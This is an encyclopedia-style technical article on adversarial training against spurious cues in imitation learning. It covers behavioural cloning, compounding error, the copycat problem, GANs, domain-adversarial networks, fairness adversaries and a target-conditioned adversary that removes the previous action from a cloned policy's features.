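# Adversarial training against spurious cues in imitation learning

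## Imitation learning and the misleading cues in demonstrations

Adversarial training against spurious cues is a technique in imitation learning, in which a machine learning system learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The system can learn to rely on something that merely accompanied the expert's actions in the recordings, and then fail when it acts alone. The technique trains a second neural network against the one learning the task, to keep the misleading information out of the learning network's internal calculations.

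### Copying an expert

A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that takes an observation and outputs an action. The observation is what the sensors record at one moment, such as a camera image or the joint angles of a robot arm. The action might be a steering angle or a motor command. A demonstration is a recording of an expert doing the task, which stores the observation and the expert's action at each step. The expert is often a human operator but can also be an existing control program.

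Behavioural cloning means training a policy by supervised learning to output the expert's action for each recorded observation. The textbook procedure in Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, is short: collect demonstrations, choose a network, choose a loss that measures the gap between the network's actions and the expert's, and adjust the network until the loss is small. For N recorded pairs of observation oᵢ and action aᵢ, and a policy π with adjustable weights θ, a common loss is

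L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ; θ),

which is low when the policy gives high probability to what the expert did. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, the usual choice is the average squared difference between the two actions. Nothing in this procedure requires the policy to act. Designers set aside some of the recordings, compute the same loss on them after training, and take this held-out error as a first sign of quality.

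Problems start during a rollout, a run in which the trained policy chooses the actions itself. Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that imitation breaks this assumption because future observations depend on earlier actions. A car that steers a little too far left gets a slightly different view of the road at the next step. A careful driver's recordings contain few views from beside the kerb, so the policy has had little practice at getting back, and its next error may well be larger. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it acts is called distribution shift, or covariate shift in the textbook.

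Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound shows how fast the damage can grow. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it, a policy that imitates a deterministic expert and errs with probability ε at each step loses at most on the order of min{T, εT²} over T steps. The square arises because a policy that never recovers from its first error loses that step and every later one. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and the policy then loses T−t+1 steps. With one error per thousand steps, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps in a run of 100 and about 18.8 in a run of 200, nearly four times as much, whereas isolated errors would lose only 0.1 and 0.2 steps. This is a worst case, and small errors do little harm in many tasks. Still, the same paper proves that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth without further assumptions about the task. *The Pitfalls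 of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) defines compounding error as the gap between a small error in the expert's own situations and a large loss when the policy runs.

### Why policies receive past observations

An observation rarely contains everything on which the right action depends, a condition known as partial observability. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of an image that shows an object's shape but leaves its mass and friction uncertain. In driving, the missing quantity is often speed. A single camera frame might show a car 20 metres ahead without showing whether it is parked or moving off. If a second frame, taken a tenth of a second later, shows the car at 19.5 metres, the gap is closing at 5 metres per second.

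Designers therefore often give the policy a window of recent observations (oₜ, oₜ₋₁ and so on) instead of only the current one. In theory the extra observations can only help, because the network can ignore any it does not need, but they also reveal what the expert has just been doing. For example, if the roadside trees are in the same place in two consecutive frames, the car was stationary and the driver was very probably braking.

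### The traffic light

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, illustrate the consequence with a driver at a red light. Suppose a 100-step recording begins with the car already stopped. The driver brakes for steps 1 to 60, the light turns green, and the driver presses the throttle for steps 61 to 100. A policy that infers the driver's previous action from the last two frames and repeats it predicts 99 of the 100 actions correctly. Its only error is at step 61, where it predicts braking although the driver has switched to the throttle.

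When the same policy drives the car, the previous action it receives is its own instead of the driver's. It brakes because it braked a step earlier. This rule doesn't depend on the traffic light, so the car never starts moving, even when the light turns green.

A held-out test gives no warning of this. A thousand further recordings of the same kind contain 100,000 steps, and the copying rule gets 1,000 of them wrong, so its score is still 99 per cent. Compare a second policy, which does respond to the light but misreads it, because of glare perhaps, on 3 steps in 100. It scores 97 per cent and it drives off. An engineer who picks the policy with the higher held-out score picks the car that stands still. The training loss gives the same ranking. If each policy assigns its preferred action a probability equal to its accuracy, the average loss is about 0.056 for the copying policy and 0.135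 for the one that responds to the light. (A copying policy that drew its actions at random from those probabilities would start eventually, after 100 steps on average, at a moment unrelated to the colour of the light.)

A policy that read the light perfectly would have a lower loss than both, but it would improve on copying at only one step in a hundred. A network can probably learn to detect whether the scenery moved more easily than it can learn to find a small coloured lamp and interpret it. Once the network has learned to copy, little error remains to drive further training. Scoring only the steps at which the expert's action changes would expose the fault, but someone has to suspect copying before thinking of that test.

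### Spurious cues, causal confusion and the copycat problem

A spurious cue is a variable that predicts the expert's action in the demonstrations but no longer predicts it reliably when the policy acts. In the example, the cue is the previous action. In the demonstrations, this action gives information about the light because the driver was watching it, but in a rollout it reflects only the policy's own earlier choice.

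Causal confusion occurs when a trained policy relies on a misleading cue, a variable that correlates with the expert's action but did not cause it. The term comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). For example, suppose a driver brakes at steps 39 and 40 because the light is red at both steps. The action at step 39 then predicts the action at step 40 without causing it. Such a cue can be present in the data without doing harm, as long as the policy does not use it.

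The misleading cue can also be the car's speed rather than its previous action. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes an "inertia problem" in cloned driving policies. In the recordings, cars that are stopped or moving slowly are mostly not accelerating, so the policy learns to predict no acceleration from low speed. As a result, it stops too often and has difficulty restarting.

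The copycat problem, named by Wen and colleagues, is a form of causal confusion in which the policy learns to repeat the previous action. They expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated from one step to the next and the policy can easily recover past actions from its inputs. Both conditions hold for most physical control tasks with a window of observations, since arms and vehicles move smoothly.

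Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, trained a drone policy by behavioural cloning on about 5.5 million frames from an expert program flying through simulated forests. The median error of the policy's velocity command was 0.02 metres per second on held-out expert frames, but it completed none of the 60 missions it flew. It crashed in just over half of them and ran out of time in the others.

To find the reason, Lee replaced one input at a time with its value from a different frame. Replacing the camera image or the goal changed the command by 0.01 metres per second. Replacing the record of the last command changed it by 0.85 and brought it close to the expert's action in the frame that the new value came from. In the expert's flights, the last command is within about 0.02 metres per second of the next one, which is also the policy's held-out error. Repeating the last command therefore matched the recordings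 almost perfectly, but it didn't work in flight. Lee is a sole author at a company, every flight took place in simulation, and each version had a single training run, so the exact figures may not carry over to other drones. The swap test is still direct evidence that this policy hardly used its camera.

### How this differs from overfitting and noise

The copying rule works equally well on fresh recordings, because the regularity behind it is real and holds as long as the expert is driving. This distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its particular training examples and does worse on new ones from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a small example in which a network learns to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. Shape separates them, but so do the number of white pixels and the position in the picture, so testing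 on more drawings from the same source cannot reveal which rule the network has learned. A standard network used position. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes a sharper form of the problem in cloned policies, where the policy that relies on the shortcut has better training and validation loss but fails badly when it controls the robot or car.

More data usually reduces overfitting, and Park and Levine (2026) tested whether it helps here in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. They built simulated manipulation tasks with a scripted expert whose demonstrations are narrow, smooth and varied, like those of humans. The expert runs fast enough to supply new recordings throughout training, so the policy has no fixed set of examples to memorise. In this setup, they compared policies with and without a window of 24 past states. The window lowered prediction error but could still reduce task success,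 which overfitting cannot explain.

Park and Levine do not claim that causal confusion explains why a policy gets worse when it receives more history. The policy might be repeating its previous action, or the larger input might give it more ways to encounter something unfamiliar, and their experiment does not separate these two explanations. Such a decline can therefore suggest causal confusion, but a test like Lee's is still needed to confirm it. Their other results further weaken the link between held-out error and performance. With fixed datasets, policies kept improving, or at least did not get worse, long after their validation loss had begun to rise. When Park and Levine rescaled some of the inputs without changing the information in them, the losses were almost indistinguishable, but success at the task differed substantially.

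Ordinary noise, such as grain in a camera image, varies independently of what the expert does. Relying on it therefore brings no lasting reduction in the loss, and with enough data a network learns to ignore it. A spurious cue does reduce the loss, and more data of the same kind strengthens the network's reliance on it. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) similarly separates core, shortcut and noise features, and notes that researchers still have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. The existing accounts it surveys all describe shortcuts as easy to learn.

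### Where the cue sits in the network

Deleting the cue from the input may not help, because the policy can copy a similar one. When Lee withheld the last command from the drone policy, the new version copied the drone's measured velocity instead, which carries nearly the same information. It also completed none of its 60 missions. With images, there is no single entry to delete. Two colour frames of 160 by 128 pixels contain 122,880 numbers, none of which gives the previous action on its own. The policy can infer that action from the differences between the frames, but it also needs those differences to judge the speed of the car ahead.

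Methods that work inside the network get around this by treating the policy as two parts in sequence. The encoder, written E, takes in the observations and condenses them into a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers, the features, written e. The action head, F, receives the features and nothing else, and computes the action from them:

eₜ = E(oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …), aₜ = F(eₜ).

Many policies already have this structure. The driving network in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, for instance, passes each image through a standard image-recognition network and feeds the result to separate heads for the controls and for speed. Everything F can use has to pass through e, so if the previous action cannot be worked out from the features, F cannot copy it, whatever the pixels contain.

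The remedy therefore changes the features e. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the spurious cue from e. The encoder learns to make that prediction fail while keeping e good enough for F to reproduce the expert's action.

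## How adversarial training works in generative modelling and domain adaptation

Researchers trained one network against another long before they applied the idea to imitation. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trace it to predictability minimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. In this method, one network produces a representation and a second predicts each unit of it from all the others. The first network learns to make its units unpredictable, so that none repeats what the others contain. The best-known form of adversarial training, which dates from 2014, instead aims to produce artificial data that look real.

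### The generative adversarial network

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers n into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator D receives a sample x and outputs the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. Both networks train on the same quantity,

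V(D, G) = 𝔼ₓ[log D(x)] + 𝔼ₙ[log(1 − D(G(n)))],

where the first average runs over the training data and the second over the random numbers. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

The discriminator's training is ordinary supervised learning. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains that V is the standard loss for a two-class classifier, apart from its sign and a factor of one half. The generator, by contrast, never receives a training image. It learns only from how changes to its samples would change the discriminator's output.

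Suppose the generator stays as it is while the discriminator trains to perfection. Let p(x) be the probability of sample x in the training data, and q(x) its probability among the generated samples. Each x then contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. The slope of this expression with respect to D(x) is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is simply the true probability that x is a training sample when half of all samples come from each source.

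The next step is to put D* back into V. Write m = (p + q)/2 for the equal mixture of the two distributions. Then D* = p/(2m) and 1 − D* = q/(2m), and each factor of 2 contributes −log 2:

V(D*, G) = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p, q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖m), is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the mean of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m). It is zero when p and q are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2, about 0.69, when they do not overlap. A generator that lowers V against a perfect discriminator therefore lowers the JSD between its samples and the data. The JSD is lowest when the generator matches the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs ½ for every sample.

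Suppose there are only two possible images, a car and a lorry. Cars make up 80 per cent of the training data but only 40 per cent of the generator's output. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.67 for a car and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 for a lorry. V is −1.214 and the divergence is 0.086. A generated car contributes log(1 − 0.67) = −1.10 to the second average and a generated lorry only −0.29, so the generator lowers V by producing more cars. When cars make up 70 per cent of its output, the best discriminator outputs 0.53 for a car and 0.40 for a lorry, and the divergence falls to 0.007. At 80 per cent, both outputs are 0.5, V is −log 4 = −1.386, and the generator cannot lower V any further.

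The two networks have to improve at a similar rate. If the generator in this example trained to convergence against the first discriminator, it would produce only cars, because a car always lowers V more than a lorry does. A new discriminator would then classify every lorry as training data, and the generator would switch to lorries. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore alternate one discriminator step with one generator step. They warn that a generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator can end up producing only a few different outputs.

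Another difficulty arises early in training, when generated samples are so poor that the discriminator confidently rejects them. If it outputs 0.01 for a generated image, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's raw score is only 0.01 in magnitude, and the generator hardly learns. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to maximize log D(G(n)) instead, which gives a slope of 0.99 and leaves the end point of training unchanged.

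The divergence argument assumes that p and q can vary freely, but a real generator can only adjust its weights. In the published version of their paper, Goodfellow and colleagues say that the proofs do not apply to such networks and point to good results in practice. By 2025, diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps, had replaced GANs for most image generation. Discriminators are still used to provide an additional loss, for example in training diffusion models that need only a few steps.

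### Domain-adversarial networks

A domain is a setting that supplies data, such as one simulator or one camera. In domain adaptation, the designer has labelled examples from a source domain, such as computer-generated street scenes, but only unlabelled examples from the target domain, such as photographs. A network trained only on the computer-generated scenes may rely on details that photographs lack.

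Two groups published the same remedy in 2014. Ajakan, Germain and colleagues (2014) tested it on product reviews in *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks*, and Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) tested it on images in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. The two groups then presented their combined theory and experiments in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015).

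Their network has an encoder E and features e, as a policy does, but a task head F that predicts a label, for instance car or lorry, replaces the action head. A third part, the domain classifier D, also reads e and predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Writing θ, φ and ψ for the weights of E, F and D, the objective is

J(θ, φ, ψ) = L_task(θ, φ) − λ L_dom(θ, ψ).

L_task is the loss of the task head on the labelled source examples, and L_dom is the loss of the domain classifier on examples from both domains. Training minimises J over the encoder and head weights and maximises it over the domain-classifier weights. Because L_dom has a minus sign in J, maximising J over the domain-classifier weights minimises the classifier's loss. The weight λ sets how strongly the encoder is trained to confuse the domain classifier.

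Networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of a loss gives its slope with respect to each weight, and training moves every weight a small step, of size μ, against its slope. For the three parts, Ganin and Lempitsky give these updates:

φ ← φ − μ ∂L_task/∂φ

ψ ← ψ − μ ∂L_dom/∂ψ

θ ← θ − μ (∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_dom/∂θ)

Training updates the head and the domain classifier to each lower their own loss, and updates the encoder to lower the task loss and raise the domain loss. If the minus sign before λ were a plus, training would make the domains easier to tell apart.

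Standard software computes all these slopes in one backward pass, which starts at the losses and works back towards the input. Gradient reversal applies the minus sign during that pass. Ganin and Lempitsky insert a layer between the encoder and the domain classifier that leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. The layer has no trainable weights. The backward pass reaches the domain classifier before the reversal layer, so the classifier receives its normal gradient and the encoder receives the flipped one.

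For a single encoder weight, suppose that L_task has slope −0.5 and L_dom has slope −2, so increasing the weight would lower both losses. With λ = 0.1, the combined slope is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the weight still increases, though more slowly than it would for the task alone. With λ = 0.5, the combined slope is −0.5 + 1 = +0.5, and the weight decreases. The encoder then loses some information that is useful for the task because that information also reveals too much about the domain. The two slopes cancel at λ = 0.25.

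Ganin and colleagues show the effect on a toy problem. The source data are two interlocking crescents of 150 labelled points each, and the target data are 300 unlabelled points from the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source correctly but misclassified part of the target. The same network with the reversed gradient, at λ = 6, classified both correctly.

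Training can be unstable. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a paper on speech synthesis, notes that an unusual data point can produce a very large gradient in the classifier, and that earlier researchers capped the gradient for this reason. It also describes gradient reversal as applying beyond domain adaptation, since the classifier may predict any unwanted bias in the training data. Another extension is domain generalisation, in which the designer has several source domains but no target examples. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) studies when the method works in that setting. In 2025 and 2026, gradient reversal remains a common baseline for methods that adapt a network to a new domain.

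### Why indistinguishable domains should help

The motivation is a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues that limits the error on the target. Let errₛ(h) and errₜ(h) be the error rates of a task head h on source and target features. Let h* be the head with the smallest combined error, and call that combined error β = errₛ(h*) + errₜ(h*). Whenever h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two heads disagree. Therefore

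errₜ(h) ≤ errₜ(h*) + Pₜ[h ≠ h*].

Now compare how often two heads disagree on source features and on target features. Define the distance d between the domains as twice the largest such difference over all pairs of heads. Then Pₜ[h ≠ h*] is at most Pₛ[h ≠ h*] + d/2. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so Pₛ[h ≠ h*] is at most errₛ(h) + errₛ(h*). Combining these steps gives the bound in the form that Ganin and Lempitsky use:

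errₜ(h) ≤ errₛ(h) + d/2 + β.

The designer can measure the source error directly. The distance d looks harder, since it involves every pair of heads, but a domain classifier provides an estimate. Suppose the classifier receives equal numbers of source and target examples and outputs 1 for "target". Its error rate is ε = ½(Pₛ[D = 1] + Pₜ[D = 0]), which rearranges to Pₜ[D = 1] − Pₛ[D = 1] = 1 − 2ε. One possible rule for the classifier is to output 1 whenever two particular heads disagree. If the classifier is flexible enough to represent all such rules, the best one separates the domains at least as well as any pair of heads does, and so

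d ≤ 2(1 − 2ε).

Ajakan and colleagues use the right-hand side, the proxy distance, to measure how far apart two domains are. This distance is 0 when the domain classifier does no better than guessing, 1.6 when it misclassifies 10 per cent of examples and 2 when it makes no errors.

If the source error is 5 per cent, β is 2 per cent and the best domain classifier errs on 40 per cent of examples, then half the proxy distance is 0.2, and the bound limits the target error to 5 + 2 + 20 = 27 per cent. If adversarial training raises the source error to 6 per cent and the domain classifier's error to 49 per cent, the bound falls to 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 per cent. A small increase in source error can therefore be worthwhile.

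This calculation keeps β at 2 per cent, but β depends on the features and can change as the encoder trains. Suppose the encoder maps generated cars and photographed lorries to one set of features, and generated lorries and photographed cars to another. With equal numbers of each, the domain classifier can do no better than chance and the source error can be zero, but a head with zero source error then mislabels every photograph. The bound still holds because β has risen to 1. The objective uses no target labels, so it has no term that would prevent this.

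### The best predictor's loss is a conditional entropy

The same calculation applies to the GAN's discriminator, the domain classifier and the adversary against a spurious cue, because each predicts a variable z from an input e. For the discriminator, z is whether a sample is real or generated. For the domain classifier, it is the domain, and for an adversary used to train a cloned driving policy, it might be the previous action.

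Suppose a predictor r assigns probability r(z | e) to each possible value of z, and its loss is minus the log of the probability it gave to the true value. If p(z | e) is the true distribution of z given e, the average loss has two parts:

𝔼[−log r(z | e)] = H(z | e) + 𝔼ₑ[KL(p(z | e) ‖ r(z | e))].

The first part is the conditional entropy, H(z | e) = 𝔼[−log p(z | e)], which is the uncertainty about z that remains once e is known. The second part is never negative and is zero only if r equals the true distribution, so the lowest possible loss is H(z | e).

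The mutual information between e and z measures how much e reduces the uncertainty about z:

I(e; z) = H(z) − H(z | e).

H(z), the uncertainty about z without any features, depends only on the data, so the encoder cannot change it. If the encoder raises the best predictor's loss, it therefore lowers the mutual information between e and z by the same amount. The best predictor's loss is at most H(z), and at that point e and z are independent.

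If the cue is braking half the time and throttle the other half, H(z) is log 2, or 0.69. When the features identify the cue correctly 90 per cent of the time, the best predictor's loss is 0.33 and the mutual information is 0.37. If the encoder reduces that accuracy to 60 per cent, the loss rises to 0.67 and the mutual information falls to 0.02.

The GAN result is a special case. With equal numbers of real and generated samples, the mutual information between a sample and its origin is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions. In the car and lorry example, the best discriminator's average loss is 0.607, and subtracting this from ln 2 (about 0.693) gives the 0.086 found earlier. The same identity applies to features from two domains.

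All of this assumes the best possible predictor. A weaker adversary has a loss above H(z | e), which makes the features seem to contain less information about z than they do. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary may still recover what a weak one missed.

### Adversaries for fairness, with and without the true label

In research on fairness, z is a property of a person, such as gender or race, that should not influence a decision. Deleting it from the input is rarely enough, because other inputs can reveal it, as the drone's velocity revealed its last command.

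Edwards and Storkey instead train an encoder whose output goes to three networks: a predictor that estimates the outcome, a decoder that reconstructs the input, and an adversary that predicts the sensitive variable. The encoder's loss is a weighted sum of the prediction error, the reconstruction error and the adversary's success. If the loss included only the adversary's success, the encoder could produce the same features for everyone, which would be useless for any task. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) uses a related design that gives the decoder the sensitive variable directly, so that reconstruction does not require the features to contain it.

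Edwards and Storkey aim for demographic parity, which means the model gives positive decisions to the same share of each group. They tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earned over $50,000, and on hospital records, predicting whether a patient would be readmitted. On both, it balanced accuracy and parity better than an earlier method based on clustering, across most of the trade-offs they tried. Giving the adversary more weight reduced the difference between groups, but only up to a point. An adversary that was too good left the encoder with weak gradients, and one that was too poor gave it gradients with little information. It sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy passed a threshold such as 90 per cent, and to pause the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60 per cent.

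*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains the adversary to predict the group z from the model's prediction ŷ instead of its features. The resulting fairness condition depends on whether the adversary also receives the true outcome y. If it receives only ŷ, its lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy H(z | ŷ). If the model raises this to H(z), its predictions are independent of the group, which is demographic parity. If the adversary receives both ŷ and y, its lowest possible loss is H(z | ŷ, y), which the model can raise to at most H(z | y). At that maximum, the predictions contain no information about the group beyond what the true outcome gives. This condition, equality of odds, requires equal error rates across groups for each true outcome.

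The choice matters in Zhang and colleagues' census test set, where 10.9 per cent of women and 30.0 per cent of men had high incomes. Even a perfectly accurate model would predict high incomes more often for men. An adversary given only the predictions would penalise the model for this, but one also given the true incomes would not, because perfect predictions would add no information.

Zhang and colleagues trained a simple income model with the true label available to the adversary and obtained these results:

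| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Share predicted to have a high income | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The error rates became nearly equal, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent. The last row, calculated from their published counts, shows that demographic parity still does not hold, though this training did not aim for it. The error rates converged partly because the model made more mistakes. It wrongly classed 313 women as high earners, up from 120, and missed 1,416 high-earning men, up from 1,194. Until Zhang and colleagues increased the adversary's weight gradually during training, the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equality of odds.

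In a synthetic example from the same paper, the model receives a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that tends to be higher in group 1. It learned a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r without an adversary, and roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6 with an adversary for demographic parity. The second model still uses r, but subtracts it to cancel the group's influence on u, so in this example access to the unwanted variable helps the model remove its effect on the score.

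For a driver whose actions rarely change, the true label matters even more. In the traffic-light recording, with 60 steps of braking followed by 40 of throttle, the uncertainty about the previous action is 0.67. The current action alone removes 0.62 of it, because the driver switches only once. Features that let the policy reproduce the expert's current action must therefore contain at least that much information about the previous one. An adversary that receives only the features penalises the policy for being right. If it also receives the expert's current action a, it can penalise only the surplus information,

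I(e; z | a) = H(z | a) − H(z | e, a).

Researchers have since applied the method to tasks other than decisions about people. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) applies it to translation and describes a 2019 text classifier by Kumar and colleagues, in which an adversary limits the influence of confounding details, such as the mention of a particular country, when the task is to identify a language. Such a detail resembles a spurious cue in a demonstration. In 2025 and 2026, open-source fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn offer adversarial debiasing.

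### Judging outputs and removing cues

A GAN's discriminator evaluates finished samples, and the generator learns only from its gradient. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests that the discriminator is more like a teacher than an opponent. The ratio D*/(1 − D*) equals p/q, which is how common a sample is in the data relative to the generator's output. In the example, the ratio is 2 for cars and one third for lorries, so the generator should produce more cars and fewer lorries. Training succeeds when the generator's outputs match the data.

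An adversary used against a spurious cue takes the policy's internal features as input and adds a penalty to the behavioural cloning loss. Without the adversary, the policy would still learn from that loss. The adversary's gradient trains the features to exclude the cue but contains no information about which action is right. Goodfellow and colleagues make a similar distinction between GANs, where competition is the sole training criterion, and predictability minimisation, where it only regularises a network that is learning another task.

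A domain classifier tells two sources apart, as a GAN's discriminator does, but it takes features as input and is used to remove a cue, the domain, from them. Imitation learning also uses discriminators to guide training, most directly in generative adversarial imitation learning, where a discriminator that distinguishes expert from policy behaviour supplies the reward. The policy learns to reproduce a spurious cue if the discriminator supplying its reward relies on that cue. When an adversary is too weak to remove a cue, the cue stays in the features and the policy can go on using it.

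"Adversarial training" also commonly means training on adversarial examples. To make one, a researcher uses a classifier's gradient to find a tiny change to an input that a person would not notice but that makes the classifier give the wrong answer. Adding these inputs to the training set with their correct labels makes the classifier less sensitive to such changes. This method needs no second network, and it does not remove a chosen variable from the features. A driving policy trained this way might withstand small changes to its camera images but still copy its previous action.

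## Removing the previous action from a cloned policy

In the copycat problem, the spurious cue is the expert's previous action. Wen and colleagues measured how much ordinary cloned policies repeat their own actions, then built an adversary against this cue in 2020.

### How much clones repeat themselves

Wen and colleagues ran their experiments on six simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that researchers often use to compare control methods. Hopper is a single leg that must hop forward. Walker2d and HalfCheetah are two-legged bodies that move in a vertical plane, Ant has four legs, Humanoid resembles a person, and Reacher is an arm that must touch a target. For each robot, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The expert had complete information about its body, while the clones received only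 joint positions, without velocities or external forces.

The clones therefore received the last two observations. The difference between them gives the velocity, but it also reveals much of the command the motors have just carried out.

To measure repetition, Wen and colleagues recorded the actions of each expert and each clone. They trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine, without observations. A low error means that a policy's actions are largely predictable from its earlier ones.

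| Robot | Error on expert's actions | Error on clone's actions | Ratio | Clone's reward as share of expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.0691 | 0.0066 | 10.5 | 75% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0011 | 8.0 | 16% |
| Humanoid | 0.693 | 0.018 | 38.5 | 11% |
| Reacher | 0.000015 | 0.000003 | 4.6 | – |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0046 | 5.4 | 24% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0297 | 3.3 | 61% |

The clone's actions are easier to predict than the expert's for all six robots. Wen and colleagues also report that clones with higher ratios tend to earn less. This relation is loose across the six robots. Humanoid and HalfCheetah fit it, but Ant has the second-highest ratio and its clone comes closest to its expert. Reacher's rewards are negative (−64 for the clone and −10 for the expert), so the clone's share of the expert's reward would mean little.

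The measure alone cannot show that copying caused the failures, because a fallen robot lying still also produces predictable commands. The rollouts make the link more plausible. One Walker2d clone fell because its right knee kept repeating the previous action and stayed extended when it should have bent. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

Comparing clones with and without history would have missed most of the reward lost by copying the previous action, because the second observation raised the reward for five of the six robots, for example from 1,300 to 1,750 on Ant. Humanoid did slightly worse with it, at 565 against 587, but that difference is well within the variation between training runs. A clone can therefore benefit from its history and still lose reward by copying.

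*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes when training will favour copying. The argument assumes that the expert's action changes unpredictably at a small fraction of steps, and that copying has an error of 1 at each of these steps and 0 elsewhere, so its average loss equals that fraction. Training therefore favours copying over the policy that would earn the most reward whenever that policy has a higher loss. In the traffic-light example, copying was wrong at 1 per cent of steps and the policy that responded to the light at 3 per cent. Smoother expert behaviour lowers the error from copying, and noisy or complicated observations raise the error of the other policy. Wen, Lin and colleagues call this argument less than rigorous, since some third policy might beat copying on both loss and reward.

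### Why the adversary receives the current action

The simplest adversary predicts the previous action from the features alone, and the encoder learns to maximise the conditional entropy H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ). If the encoder succeeded completely, the policy would lose information it needs.

Suppose a driver brakes half the time and presses the throttle half the time, and repeats the previous action with probability 0.9. Without any other information, the uncertainty about the current action is 1 bit. Given the previous action, it is

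H(aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

By symmetry, H(aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) is also 0.469, so the two actions share 0.531 bits. Now take any features e that contain no information about the previous action, so that I(e; aₜ₋₁) = 0. Then

I(e; aₜ) ≤ I(e; aₜ₋₁) + I(e; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≤ 0 + H(aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = 0.469.

These features can carry at most 0.469 of the 1 bit that the policy needs to reproduce the driver's current action.

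Making the features independent of the previous action limits how often the policy can match the driver. The action head receives only the features, so its choice must also be independent of the previous action. Suppose it chooses throttle with frequency q, whether the previous action was throttle or braking. After throttle, the driver chooses throttle 90 per cent of the time, so the policy and the driver can agree in at most a share 0.1 + q of cases. After braking, the driver chooses throttle 10 per cent of the time, so the limit is 1.1 − q. These limits hold for q between 0.1 and 0.9, where their average is 0.6. Outside that range the average is lower. The policy can therefore match the driver at most 60 per cent of the time, even if its camera shows the traffic light perfectly, whereas copying the previous action matches the driver 90 per cent of the time.

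Wen and colleagues' solution is to give the adversary the expert's current action as a second input. This target-conditioned adversary predicts aₜ₋₁ from eₜ and aₜ together, and the encoder learns to maximise H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ). The penalty now applies only to the surplus information I(eₜ; aₜ₋₁ | aₜ), just as an adversary with the true outcome penalises only surplus information about a person's group. For the same driver, the quantities in bits are:

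| Content of the features | Information about current action | Penalised without current action | Penalised with current action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current action | 1 | 0.531 | 0 |
| Previous action | 0.531 | 1 | 0.469 |
| Both actions | 1 | 1 | 0.469 |

The target-conditioned adversary does not penalize features equal to the current action, because it already receives that action as input. Features equal to the previous action incur the largest possible penalty, because they remove all 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the previous action that remain once the current action is known. Features that carry no information also incur no penalty, so the encoder still needs the imitation loss to learn anything useful.

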